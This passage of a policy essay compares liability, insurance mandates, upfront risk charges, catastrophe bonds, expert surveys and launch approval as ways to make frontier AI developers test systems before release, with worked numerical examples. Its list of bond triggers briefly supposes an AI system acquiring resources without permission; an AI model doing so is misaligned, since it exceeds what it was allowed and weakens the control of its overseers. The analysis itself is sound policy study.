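Suppose the developer in the running example must buy a $20 billion policy. Its untested system has a 1% chance of costing the insurer the full $20 billion, so the fair premium, which equals expected claims, is $0.2 billion. After a year of perfect testing, the fair premium is zero. Waiting that year saves the developer $0.2 billion in premium and $1 billion in expected payments from its own assets, but costs it $9.9 billion in expected profit. Each week of delay costs about $190 million, so the developer would be willing to wait about six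 weeks with the policy, compared with five without it.

Real insurers would charge much more than the fair premium for such an unfamiliar risk. After talking to insurers, Trout expects cover for AI catastrophes to cost 6% to 10% of the policy limit, even for policies of a few hundred million dollars. At 10%, the $20 billion policy would cost $2 billion. However, only the discount for testing affects the launch date. If the rate fell from 10% to 6% after a successful test, waiting would save the developer about $0.8 billion, but the rate would have to fall by about 45 percentage points to make the developer wait.

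### How much cover insurers can supply

The developer would need about $990 billion of cover for the premium alone to offset the cost of delay. If the $100 billion it could already lose is also counted, $890 billion would be enough. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could provide at most about $20 billion to one company. The largest single policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions, and some companies hold several.

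The US property and casualty insurance industry had a surplus (assets minus what insurers owe) of about $1.1 trillion in 2023, which backs its policies on homes, cars and businesses. Trout estimates that insurers have promised $30 trillion to $45 trillion in total under those policies, which they can afford because few policyholders claim at once. But a single event could require insurers to pay out a $990 billion policy on one AI system in full, and the same event would probably trigger claims on many other policies.

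The risk of an AI catastrophe is also hard to pool or price. There are only a few frontier developers, they build their systems in similar ways, and there are no loss records because no such catastrophe has happened.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that missing records are only part of the problem. A simple insurance model combines the frequency and size of losses. Estimating either requires some idea of what could go wrong, and some AI catastrophes may be ones nobody has imagined. They propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and that independent underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each, with both groups repeating the exercise regularly.

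The US Treasury already does part of this for terrorism. Each year it describes an attack in detail and requires all but the smallest insurers to estimate their losses, according to Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), who recommend a similar exercise for AI. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane hitting data centers in Virginia with a cyberattack on a cloud provider. The terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year, so an AI version would be worth trying. It could help an insurer estimate the size of a loss. But insurers in the terrorism exercise assume the attack happens, so a similar exercise for AI would provide little evidence about the probability of a loss. A discount for testing would depend on that probability and on how much a year of testing reduced it.

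### Small developers and large ones

An insurance mandate has the most effect on a developer with few assets. Suppose a launch has a 1% chance of causing a $20 billion loss. A start-up with $1 billion can lose only that amount, so testing saves it $10 million in expected payments. If it had to buy full cover at a fair price, testing would save it $200 million. A developer with $100 billion would pay for the whole loss itself, so it already expects to save $200 million by testing. Insurance would replace that expected payment with an equal premium, giving the developer no new reason to wait.

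If the loss is $20 trillion, even the richer developer has slightly more at stake with insurance, because the catastrophe would use up both the policy and its own assets. A developer in the running example would wait a year if the chance of danger exceeded the threshold in this table, assuming fair premiums that fall to zero after a successful test. Society's threshold is 0.5%.

| Reachable assets | No cover | $2 billion of cover | $20 billion | $990 billion |
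|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $10 billion | 50% | 45% | 25% | 1.0% |
| $100 billion | 9.1% | 8.9% | 7.7% | 0.9% |
| $500 billion | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 0.7% |

Even these small improvements disappear if the law lets a developer self-insure, because it could then meet the requirement with money it already stands to lose.

The economist Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of oil and gas producers in Texas, which Trout cites, fits this pattern. After the state introduced an insurance requirement, some small producers left the industry and environmental outcomes improved, but production by the largest companies did not change. The requirement was useful because small producers can do serious local damage. In frontier AI, however, the companies most able to build a catastrophic system are likely to be among the richest.

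### When insurance makes companies safer

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because it has less incentive to prevent harm that somebody else will pay for. This problem is called moral hazard. If the developer with $100 billion bought full cover against the $20 billion loss at a premium that didn't depend on testing, testing would no longer save it any money.

Trout (2025) argues that insurers reduce harm despite moral hazard when two conditions hold. First, companies must already be taking too little care for a reason insurers can correct. Second, insurers must do enough to prevent losses, through inspections, safety conditions, research or risk-based prices, to outweigh the moral hazard they create.

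Studies of pollution insurance support the distinction. Trout reports that cover for small, frequent pollution has sometimes increased harm or done little good, while cover for rare disasters such as leaks from storage tanks has tended to reduce harm. Insurers can learn about small losses by waiting for claims, but a single catastrophe could ruin them, so they have more reason to inspect catastrophic risks in advance. Close monitoring can also work for ordinary risks. Trout cites a study in which American drivers who let their insurers monitor them became 30% safer.

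In frontier AI, Trout thinks that inability to pay is not the main problem that insurers could correct, because the largest developers could pay a $20 billion claim. He sees more potential in several other distortions:

- Developers are racing for market share, and preventing a rare disaster wins them few customers. An insurer does not face the same choice between safety research and more capable products.
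- Safety research benefits rivals that did not pay for it, so each developer does too little. An insurer that covers the whole industry would gain from the research wherever it prevented a loss. American car insurers jointly fund a research institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes.
- Developers share a reputation, and the one that most underestimates a danger is likely to launch first. A common insurer could impose the same minimum standards on all of them.
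- Overconfident founders may neglect rare disasters, which insurers have more practice at thinking about.

These effects could change a launch date without an enormous premium. The developer in the running example would accept a five-week test, so an insurer that paid for research into faster testing might achieve more than one that raised its prices. An outside estimate of the risk could also correct a developer that had honestly misjudged it. But a developer that correctly put the risk at 1% would still gain $8.7 billion by launching at once with a $20 billion policy.

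Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells AI insurance and could benefit if governments required it. Trout (2026) states in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that he finished the research before joining the company and that the company did not fund it.

### A narrow mandate and a mutual

Trout warns against a broad mandate that would require many AI companies to buy perhaps $100 million of cover each. Insurers would compete for these customers, exclude catastrophes where they could, and wait for claims data before adjusting their prices. The largest developers would use pure captives, which are insurers that a business owns and uses only to insure itself. A captive has little reason to challenge its parent's launch plans, and any claim it paid would come out of the parent's own money.

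He would instead require only the developers of the most advanced models to buy cover, and only against specified catastrophes. Each would need a policy of perhaps $2 billion or more from an insurer that has a strong credit rating and is not a pure captive. The insurer could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure or harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Few existing insurers would sell such a policy. Trout expects insurers to stop offering enough coverage somewhere above $500 million, well short of $2 billion. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they refused, the government could make insurance companies cover the risk together through a joint underwriting association, probably at higher premiums.

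A mutual has practical advantages. Its members employ many of the people who understand the technology, and they share any savings from preventing losses. It could also spread the cost of research. Trout notes that mutuals account for nearly all of the best-known cases in which insurers acted like effective regulators.

The mutual could also refuse to cover an untested system, and the mandate would then forbid the launch. This power matters more than the mutual's premiums. But an insurer with $20 billion at risk would save only $0.2 billion in expected claims by insisting on a year's wait, so if the developer offered $1 billion for immediate cover, both would expect to gain. The power to refuse would protect the public only if the insurer had a reason to reject such offers, such as fear of bankruptcy or a rule against accepting them. With that rule, the insurer would in effect be deciding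 whether to approve the launch.

As with shared liability, rivals might use their influence to delay a safe launch. Trout notes that no single member would control the board and that American law does not let insurers organise an outright boycott. However, neither protection would stop the majority from demanding further tests. An independent body could hear appeals, but it would need enough expertise to judge the system itself.

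### What cyber insurance suggests

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers will make AI developers safer. As Trout summarises their 2025 argument, insurers are unlikely to set prices that give developers a reason to reduce risk. They base this largely on cyber insurance, where premiums have depended mostly on easily checked facts such as a company's size and industry, and much less on how well it protects its computers.

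Trout accepts that insurers will struggle to price individual AI systems, but argues that even crude premiums would discourage excessive activity, because a company that deployed more AI would pay more. This is a reasonable defence of insurance in general, but it helps little with launch timing. If a premium depends only on a developer's size, the developer pays the same before and after testing. Such a premium may prevent a barely profitable launch, but it doesn't reward the developer for delaying a launch to run tests.

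Many cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying on annual questionnaires, and they require basic protections such as a second proof of identity at login. AI insurers could similarly attack a system in controlled tests before covering it. Such tests are cheaper than testing a nuclear plant to destruction, but they would have to find the dangers that matter, and developers change their systems often.

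Schwarcz and Wolff also found that insurers sometimes reduce legal claims without reducing harm. After a cyberattack, an insurer may provide lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company, so that the findings cannot be used as evidence of negligence. The company then learns less about how to prevent the next attack. An AI insurer might likewise discourage a developer from recording worrying test results. Trout would respond with disclosure rules and strict liability for catastrophes. Under strict liability, a developer is liable whether or not it was careless, so it has less reason to hide evidence of carelessness.

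Cyber insurance has at least been profitable. The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused about $3 billion of insured losses in 2017, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32% of that year's premiums in claims. Trout takes this as evidence that insurers can price the risk across all their customers. But NotPetya alone cost about $10 billion worldwide, so most of the damage was uninsured, and Trout acknowledges that insurers protect themselves with exclusions and low coverage limits. Their profits are therefore weak evidence that they could price a catastrophe they had to cover in full.

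Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz made a more general case against relying on insurers in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). One of their arguments, as Trout reports it, is that an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a rival that spent nothing on safety and offers a lower premium. Insurers can also underprice risks to win business. However, Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can be effective, which is partly why Trout wants a single insurer for frontier AI.

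Under a negligence rule, courts often judge a company's care by comparing it with the rest of its industry. If one insurer covered every developer, research that raised the industry's standard could expose all its customers to more claims. The insurer would want each developer to meet the existing standard but might resist a higher one. Trout therefore thinks strict liability fits his proposal better than negligence.

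### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for Trout's plan. American utilities largely refused to build commercial reactors without affordable insurance, and Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The act now provides compensation for an accident at a large reactor in layers:

- The operator buys $500 million of private cover for each site. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, provides it.
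- If claims exceed that amount, all operators contribute up to about $166 million for each reactor they run, in instalments of at most about $25 million a year. With 95 reactors, this adds nearly $16 billion.
- The industry's liability then stops, at about $16.3 billion in total. Congress has promised to consider further compensation but has not set aside money for it.

These amounts date from adjustments in 2023 and 2024, and Congress has extended the act to the end of 2065. The private layer shows how slowly insurance capacity can grow. According to Trout, the pool's maximum cover, adjusted for inflation, is not much larger than it was in 1957.

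Insurers have nonetheless judged nuclear risk fairly well. The pool inspects plants and charges worse ones more. A 1981 study inferred from the pool's premiums that insurers expected one serious accident in about 400 years of running a reactor, while a government report had estimated one in 20,000 years. Accident records later showed that the insurers were closer. This is encouraging for insuring AI, though nuclear engineers were judging a few known reactor designs that changed slowly.

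The precedent is less encouraging about whether insurance prevents accidents. The Three Mile Island plant was insured by the pool when it had its accident in 1979. Operators had also been liable for one another's accidents since 1975, much as Friedman proposes for AI developers, but they did little to police each other. They created an institute to inspect plants only after the accident, as well as a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to belong to the institute. Trout suggests that contributions due only after a disaster were too remote to change operators' behaviour.

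Serious incidents at American plants have since become much rarer. Insurers probably helped, but a federal regulator could also withdraw a plant's licence, and the accident had frightened the whole industry. The mutual mainly covers damage to its members' own plants and their loss of power production, which members would want to prevent even if they cared nothing for their neighbours. An AI mutual would mostly cover harm to other people, so its members would have less reason to make it strict.

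The cap is a subsidy if operators would otherwise have to pay for larger losses, and its value is the expected harm they no longer have to pay for. Carpenter and colleagues note that one scenario in the Treasury's terrorism exercise, an attack on nuclear plants that released radioactive material, produced losses of more than $240 billion. If a reactor had a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a loss that size, about $220,000 of expected harm a year would lie above the cap. At one in 100,000, the figure would be $2.2 million. Without the cap, many operators would go bankrupt before paying for a loss that size, so the cap is worth less than these figures. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that it was worth less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

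The same cap would be more harmful in the running example. Bankruptcy already leaves $199 billion of the $200 billion of expected harm unpaid, and a $16 billion cap would add only $0.8 billion to that. But the cap would also cut the most the developer could lose from $100 billion to $16 billion, which would raise its threshold for waiting from 9.1% to about 38%. Lawmakers who copied the nuclear layers would therefore need to keep the cap well above what the richest developer could pay, or rely on a regulator to control launches.

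### The market in late 2026

Trout found that existing business policies probably cover most of the AI losses seen so far, such as those from false chatbot answers. Few of these policies mention AI, but courts tend to interpret unclear wording in the customer's favour. Insurers have begun to remove this accidental cover. In November 2025, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI. Most policies already exclude war and failures of critical infrastructure, so the largest AI losses would often be uninsured even without a new exclusion.

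Other insurers, including start-ups such as Armilla AI and Testudo and established companies such as Chubb and Munich Re, sell cover made for AI. These products cover small and medium-sized accidents that harm customers, which helps a young AI company win contracts but is almost irrelevant to a $20 trillion loss. The developers of the largest models have trouble buying even ordinary amounts of cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. At a 1% chance of a total loss, the fair premium for that cover would be $3 million.

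When it filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026, Anthropic warned investors that a single insurer, or even the entire industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The company's current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. Companies list remote dangers in such filings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, but its description of the insurance market agrees with Trout's.

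Anthropic's insurance also did not cover all of a much smaller loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The filing disclosed that insurance for directors and officers was becoming more expensive, and that some of Anthropic's promises to compensate others had no upper limit. Such promises could leave less money for the victims of a catastrophe.

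The filing also shows how quickly a fixed insurance requirement can become outdated. In 2025 Trout thought a sudden $20 billion liability could bankrupt Anthropic, though it might be able to raise more money. By the time of the filing, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026). If a court could collect all of it, a $20 billion policy would increase the money available to victims by only about 15%. But Anthropic had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, and after a catastrophe its suppliers might compete with victims for whatever was left.

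## Charging for the risk before launch

A government could charge the developer for the expected harm at launch, instead of seeking damages after a catastrophe. The main advantage is that the expected harm is much smaller than the harm from a catastrophe. If the chance of danger is 1%, the $2 trillion liability scaled to the developer's share of the benefit becomes a $20 billion charge. With $100 billion of assets, the developer could pay that charge but not the full $2 trillion.

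With this charge, launching now is worth $177 billion to the developer. Waiting is still worth $188.1 billion if a system that passes a year of perfect testing can launch without paying the charge, so the developer waits. The smallest charge that makes it wait is $8.9 billion.

Bankruptcy can shield a developer from paying damages after a catastrophe, but not from a charge due before launch, because a developer that cannot pay the charge cannot launch. A company with little cash but a valuable system could raise the money, since investors would provide $20 billion for a launch worth $197 billion.

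Scaling matters as much for the charge as it does for liability. At a 0.1% chance of danger, the developer should launch, but a charge for the full expected harm would make it wait. The scaled charge is only $2 billion, so the developer launches.

### When the authority gets the risk wrong

An upfront charge depends mainly on the estimate of the danger made by the authority that sets it, whereas liability depends on the developer's estimate. If the authority believes the chance of danger is 0.1% when it is 1%, it charges $2 billion. Launching now is then worth $195 billion to the developer, more than waiting is, so the developer launches and society loses $101 billion.

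A smaller mistake would have the same effect. The scaled charge reaches $8.9 billion only if the authority estimates the chance of danger at about 0.45% or more. If the actual chance is 1%, an authority whose estimate is less than about half of that will charge too little.

An upfront charge has an advantage when the developer, rather than the authority, misjudges the risk. Suppose the developer puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and the authority correctly puts it at 1%. The developer would launch even if it could pay $2 trillion in damages, but the $20 billion charge makes it wait regardless of its own estimate, as long as it expects to pass the test.

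If developers could pay any damages, the choice between liability and a charge before launch would depend on whether developers or the authority could better estimate the risk. But developers can't pay for a $20 trillion loss, so a charge based on even a rough official estimate may be more effective than a large damages bill that nobody could collect. The authority doesn't have to be certain, because it can base the charge on its average estimate.

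### Lowering the charge after testing

A charge that stays the same after testing gives the developer almost no extra reason to wait. If the developer owes $20 billion whenever it launches, waiting saves it only $0.2 billion in expected charges, because it has a 1% chance of finding the danger and never launching. With the charge, waiting is worth $168.3 billion and launching now is worth $177 billion, so the developer still launches immediately.

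The developer will wait only if a successful test lowers the charge to about $11.2 billion or less. If the test catches only half of dangerous systems, a pass reduces the chance of danger to about 0.5% and the scaled charge to about $10 billion, which is just low enough for the developer to wait. Society also gains little from such a weak test, so the developer and society roughly agree about waiting.

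The charge should also depend on how much harm a launch could do. If the danger appears only in use, the developer should pay $2 billion for a release to a tenth of users that exposes society to a tenth of the loss. The trial is then worth about $186 billion to the developer, $9 billion more than a full launch. If the authority charged $20 billion for any release, however small, the developer would skip the trial and launch to everyone.

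A developer could abuse these reductions by using an easy test to save $20 billion, so the authority would have to choose the test or at least check it. The authority also should not keep the revenue, because it would otherwise earn $20 billion from a hasty launch and nothing from a careful one.

### When developers and regulators disagree

Guerreiro and colleagues compare payments made before harm with payments made after it, in a model that allows a small trial. A developer can sell a finished algorithm over two periods. In the first, it can sell to everyone or to a limited group. In the second, after any trial results arrive, it either sells the algorithm to everyone or withdraws it. Harm to outsiders is proportional to the number of users.

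A larger trial is more likely to reveal how harmful the algorithm is, but each extra user adds less. If m people take part:

chance of learning = (m / κ)^α

Here κ is the number of users at which learning becomes certain, and α is between 0 and 1. When a trial is worthwhile, its best size is:

m = κ × (α × Λ × N / κ)^(1 / (1 − α))

N is the population. Λ is the expected later gain from the information per member of the population, divided by the net harm that one more user does today. The trial never needs more than κ users.

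Suppose the population is 1 million, κ is 100,000 and α is 0.5. If Λ is 0.1, the planner should choose a trial of 25,000 people, which has a 50% chance of revealing the harm. A developer that thinks Λ is 0.2 would choose 100,000. Developers in the model overestimate Λ because they ignore most of the harm to outsiders and are more optimistic than society about the rest.

This table shows how well each payment works in the model. The payment after harm equals the actual damage, and the charge before harm equals the damage the regulator expects, with corrections where possible.

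| Situation | Payment after harm | Charge before harm |
|---|---|---|
| Same beliefs, developer can pay in full | Best outcome | Best outcome |
| Same beliefs, payment cannot exceed revenue | Too little testing, too much release | Right final release, but the trial is too large |
| Developer is more optimistic, and the regulator knows its beliefs | Too much release | Best outcome, after correcting for beliefs |
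| Developer is more optimistic, and its beliefs are hidden | Too much release | Right final release, but the trial is usually the wrong size |

Liability works only in the first row, because it fails if the developer either underestimates the harm or cannot pay for all of it.

The upfront charge does better under the revenue limit, but it can still lead the developer to test on too many people. When the limit applies to a trial, the charge takes all the trial's revenue and still does not cover all the expected harm. The developer pays nothing for the remaining harm but benefits from the information. In a September 2024 version of the paper, Guerreiro and colleagues found that upfront charges reached the best outcome even with this limit. That version's main model assumed that a handful of users would reveal as much as thousands, so the developer would not test on extra people to learn more.

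When beliefs differ, the regulator has to make two corrections. One adjusts for the developer's low estimate of the harm it will suffer itself. The other, which applies only to the trial, adjusts for its optimism about selling the algorithm afterwards. Both depend on what the developer believes, so a developer can pay less by claiming to be pessimistic. Gans's favourable result for taxes on expected harm came from a model without this disagreement.

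Even when the regulator can't observe developers' beliefs, upfront charges can lead every developer to the right choice after the trial. The regulator can set the charge to zero if the algorithm looks beneficial and to the full price if it looks harmful. The trial itself may still be the wrong size, because one rate per user has to suit developers with different beliefs. A more complicated tax that confiscated revenue from any trial of the wrong size would remove this error too, but it would amount to a size limit enforced through taxation.

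### Why approval alone is not enough

Guerreiro and colleagues prefer that the regulator directly cap the number of users in the trial, then decide from the results whether to approve a full release. Optimistic developers always want a trial at least as large as the cap, so the regulator does not need to know what they believe. This combination reaches the best outcome in the model even if developers have limited liability. If approval did not require a trial, the regulator would have to judge an algorithm before anyone had collected the evidence.

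Earlier versions of the paper were less favourable to approval. In January 2024, Guerreiro and colleagues found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was sufficient, but that cheap testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome, even with limited liability. In the September version, they let the developer choose how far its algorithm would depart from existing technology. A regulator could threaten to reject any algorithm that departed too far, but once the developer had paid for the work, the regulator would be better off approving any algorithm that looked beneficial. Under certain conditions on how risk rises with the size of the departure, the developer therefore builds something riskier than is best for society.

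The latest version starts with a finished algorithm, so this problem doesn't arise. That is the right starting point for deciding when to launch, but it means we can infer little from the favourable result about what developers will choose to build.

The model also uses the regulator's own beliefs to evaluate every policy, so it can't show how well approval works when those beliefs are wrong. In the running example, a regulator that mistook a 1% danger for 0.1% would set the charge too low, and it would also approve the launch.

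### Trout's state indemnity scheme

The authority therefore needs good estimates, and developers have much of the relevant information. In his 2024 paper, Trout proposed a state scheme to obtain it. Developers would have to join if they trained models above a threshold of effective compute, meaning computation adjusted for algorithmic efficiency. They would pay a fee for each training run, and the government would cover losses from specified disasters.

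A government agency would estimate how bad each disaster would be. The probabilities would come from a regular survey, perhaps yearly, of independent experts and the developers. A developer that had not answered the latest survey could not train a new frontier model.

Trout wants the fees to reflect risk more closely than those in an older government scheme for nuclear power. That scheme set each plant's fee by multiplying its maximum power output by a fixed rate, so an operator could not lower the fee by running the plant more carefully.

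His own scheme could have a similar problem. He recommends basing the fee on effective compute, and his sample survey question is about how likely a disaster is for an AI trained with a given amount of it. Two developers that used the same amount would then pay the same fee, even if one launched immediately and the other tested for a year first. He expects developers to lower their fees by reducing risks, but the fee would affect the launch date only if the survey covered particular systems and the fee fell when a system passed its tests.

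A fee at the start of training covers accidents that happen before release, which a launch charge would miss. But the developer has already paid it by the time it decides when to launch, so the fee won't affect that decision unless testing earns a refund or a second fee is due at launch. The fee scale would stay fixed between surveys, so a developer that passed a test in March might have to wait until the next survey for its discount. Each extra month would cost it about $800 million in expected profit.

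The scheme could pay victims far more than a bankrupt developer could. In the running example, the government would collect $20 billion from the launch but might owe $20 trillion, so taxpayers would bear most of the cost. Trout argues that governments already carry much of this risk, because they cannot credibly promise to leave victims without help after a major disaster. He acknowledges that no government could pay for human extinction.

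Under the proposal, the fees would fund safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with many contributors than to those with one large backer. This could affect launch dates indirectly if the research made reliable tests much faster.

### Paying experts whose forecasts nobody can check

An authority can normally reward forecasters by waiting to see who was right, but this fails for catastrophes. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of an expert who estimates the chance that a firm will go bankrupt. If the firm pays for accuracy afterwards, the expert should always report a zero chance, because a bankrupt firm won't pay anyone.

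Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004. It compares experts' answers with one another, so the authority can pay them immediately. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. The score for an answer is:

ln(share who gave the answer / average share predicted)

Suppose an authority asks 100 experts whether a system's chance of being dangerous is above 0.5%. They all predict that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. Yes scores ln(30/20), or about 0.41, and no scores ln(70/80), or about −0.13. A second score penalises poor predictions. Predicting 20% costs an expert 0.03, while predicting 10% would have cost 0.15. (When predictions differ, the rule uses a geometric average.)

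"Yes" wins here because it is more common than the experts predicted, even though most of them said no. An expert who has noticed a warning sign has reason to think that others noticed it too, and should therefore expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicts. Answering honestly then gives that expert the highest expected score. This reasoning requires that the group is large, that its other members answer honestly, and that everyone started with the same beliefs and now disagrees only because they have seen different evidence. Experts on AI risk often differ in much more than the evidence they have seen.

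Experts can easily defeat the rule by colluding. If all 100 agree to say no and to predict that everyone will say no, each scores zero. If both scores have equal weight, the gains and losses in the honest survey also add up to zero. The experts as a group therefore lose nothing by lying, and any developers among them pay lower fees.

If the authority averaged 100 estimates of the probability, a developer that reported zero instead of 1% would cut its own scaled charge by $200 million. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answer when setting its own fee, or making the survey rewards large enough to outweigh the saving. But five developers that all reported zero would still save each other about $800 million apiece. Trout would also fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers and make sure that most respondents were independent. He expects developers to break any agreement to collude, because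 higher estimates would raise their rivals' fees. That motive might also lead them to exaggerate the risk.

Shared error is harder to fix because it can occur even when every expert answers honestly. Suppose the true chance of danger is 1%, but every expert has read the same misleading test results. If 95% say no and everyone predicts 95%, they all score zero, as they would if the 95% were right. The authority then charges too little and the developer launches. Adding respondents would help only if some of them had different evidence.

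Trout says the available studies fit the theory but more tests are necessary. Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 such methods, is more sceptical and does not yet recommend them for policy. In most studies of the Bayesian Truth Serum, researchers told participants that honesty would earn them the most but did not explain the scoring rule. This often made answers somewhat more honest, but perhaps only because participants believed the researchers. In one experiment, participants received no such assurance but saw their scores as they went along. They gradually claimed to recognise fewer made-up names, which is weak evidence that the scoring itself works.

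In a test of a related method, participants soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better, and people who received a flat fee were more truthful. Lehmann also notes that these methods generally assume that respondents do not care what the decision-maker does with their answers. That assumption would fail for developers answering a survey that sets their fees.

A simpler method might be to pay people for predicting the estimates of skilled forecasters. In one trial with 1,284 participants, this produced forecasts about as accurate as those from paying for correct answers. The authority could explain the method in a sentence, but it would still reward everyone for repeating the forecasters' mistakes.

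### Catastrophe bonds

Investors might provide a different estimate of the risk, since they would lose their own money if they were wrong. Reti and Weil model their proposed AI bonds on the catastrophe bonds that insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate company that holds it in safe assets. The developer pays them a yearly coupon, and if a defined disaster happens, some or all of their money goes to cover the losses.

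Because the money is already there, a developer's bankruptcy would not stop the payout. But the bond has to define what triggers it:

- A court award is accurate but slow, so victims might wait years.
- A measurable event, such as an AI system acquiring more than a set amount of resources without permission, allows a fast payout. The difficulty is finding events that reliably indicate a catastrophe.
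- Total losses across the industry avoid arguments over which company was responsible, but they also weaken each company's reason to be careful.

Reti and Weil suggest a combination, in which a technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court ruling releases it.

The coupon would include a surcharge based on an independent index of each developer's safety practices. If investors expected to lose 2% of their money a year and demanded a further four to six times that amount for taking on such an uncertain risk, the developer would pay 10% to 14% of the bond's value each year.

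This payment gives a developer a reason to delay launch only to the extent that testing would reduce it. If one developer sponsored the entire initial market of $500 million at a 14% coupon, it would pay $70 million a year. Saving all of that would cover the cost of less than three days of delay in the running example. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $5 billion within years, but saving the full $700 million coupon on that amount would still cover less than four weeks. For a year's wait to be worthwhile, the developer would need about $64 billion of bonds and a coupon that fell to zero after testing.

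The bonds might still provide useful information. Reti and Weil say that a failure to sell at plausible prices would suggest a higher risk than developers or regulators had assumed. It might also mean that investors disliked a bond likely to lose value just when their technology shares collapsed. A regulator would have to separate the two explanations before using the price to set a charge.

### Apocalypse insurance and the price of extinction

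The chance of human extinction cannot be inferred from bond prices. If a system had a 1% chance of causing a disaster that wiped out the bond but left investors alive, they would demand at least 1% of their money as compensation. If the 1% chance were of extinction instead, purely financial investors would demand nothing extra, because they would not be alive to miss the money, so the bond for the deadlier system would carry a lower risk premium.

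Ordinary insurance has the same problem, since an insurer would never have to pay out if everyone died. Some people worried about AI have therefore suggested "apocalypse insurance", in which a developer pays the people it endangers before it takes the risk, which is more like buying their permission than insuring them.

| | State indemnity | Catastrophe bonds | Apocalypse insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
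| Whom the developer pays | The government | Investors | Everyone at risk |
| What triggers the developer's payment | A training run | Each year of cover | The decision to take the risk |
| Who pays after a disaster | The government | Investors, from money set aside | Nobody |
| Whether extinction can raise the price | Yes, if the agency includes it | No, for purely financial investors | Yes |

A 1% chance of the running example's $20 trillion loss has an expected harm of $200 billion, or about $25 for each person in the world. The scaled charge would be about $2.50 each. At the arbitrary value of $5 million per life used earlier, a 1% chance of extinction would require a charge of $50,000 for each of the world's 8 billion people, or $400 trillion in total. The developer's $200 billion profit could cover only about a one in 200,000 chance of extinction.

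Those figures leave out what people might gain. Someone with an incurable disease might accept a higher risk without payment if the system could produce a cure, while a healthy, rich person might refuse any sum. A developer could never get everyone's consent, so a government would have to set the payment and decide how to count children and future generations. If the government counted all the harm and none of the benefit, it could block systems that most people would want.

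A developer might also offer people shares in its future profits instead of cash, which could still lead it to delay a launch. If it had to give away a tenth of its profit to launch an untested system, launching now would be worth about $177 billion to it, roughly the same as with the $20 billion charge. For this to work, the promise would have to be enforceable, and the developer would have to be free to keep that tenth if it tested first.

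An official price for extinction can therefore change a developer's decision because the developer pays before launch, even though nobody could collect damages after an extinction. No market can determine that price, so a public authority has to choose it, using a probability that experts may all have wrong and a value for human survival that people will dispute.

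## Making launch depend on approval

An approval rule forbids a launch until a public body, or someone it authorises, agrees. Liability, insurance and upfront charges leave the decision to the developer and change only what launching costs. With approval required, the $100 billion limit on the developer's losses no longer matters, because the authority can refuse a dangerous system however much its developer could pay. If a year of perfect testing comes first and the authority makes no mistakes, society gets the full $101 billion gain from waiting.

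The authority still has to punish anyone who launches without permission, but this is much easier than collecting damages for a catastrophe. A fine of more than $8.9 billion would make the developer wait if the fine were certain to be imposed, and the developer could pay it. Wide use inside the company would be harder to police than a public release, because outsiders might not notice it.

### Shavell's four tests

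Shavell's 1984 article compares liability with regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Shavell concluded that society is broadly right to leave ordinary accidents mostly to liability and to regulate serious hazards to health or the environment directly.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983) works out the first three points mathematically. In the model, parties differ in how much harm they could do. Each party knows how much harm it could do, but the regulator knows only the distribution across parties. Liability works as in Shavell's 1986 model, except that the chance of escaping a lawsuit further reduces what a party expects to pay. Regulation holds every party to the same standard, and the best standard suits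 a party of average risk, so safer parties take too much care and more dangerous ones take too little. Regulation is better than liability if parties' assets or the chance of a lawsuit are low enough, or if the parties are similar enough.

An advantage of liability is that it leaves the launch decision to the developer, who usually knows the system best. Suppose half of new systems have a 0.1% chance of being dangerous and half have a 1.9% chance, and the authority cannot tell them apart. If it makes them all wait a year for a perfect test, society loses $80 billion on each of the safer ones and gains $282 billion on each of the others, for an average gain of $101 billion. If the authority could tell them apart, the average gain would be $141 billion, so its ignorance costs society an average of $40 billion per system. Liability still does worse, because the developer launches both kinds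 immediately, even though it may know exactly which kind it has.

Governments may also know more about some dangers, such as weaknesses in a power grid or the plans of foreign hackers. In an extension of the model, the regulator knows about a risk that all parties share and may underestimate, and regulation can then correct their mistake.

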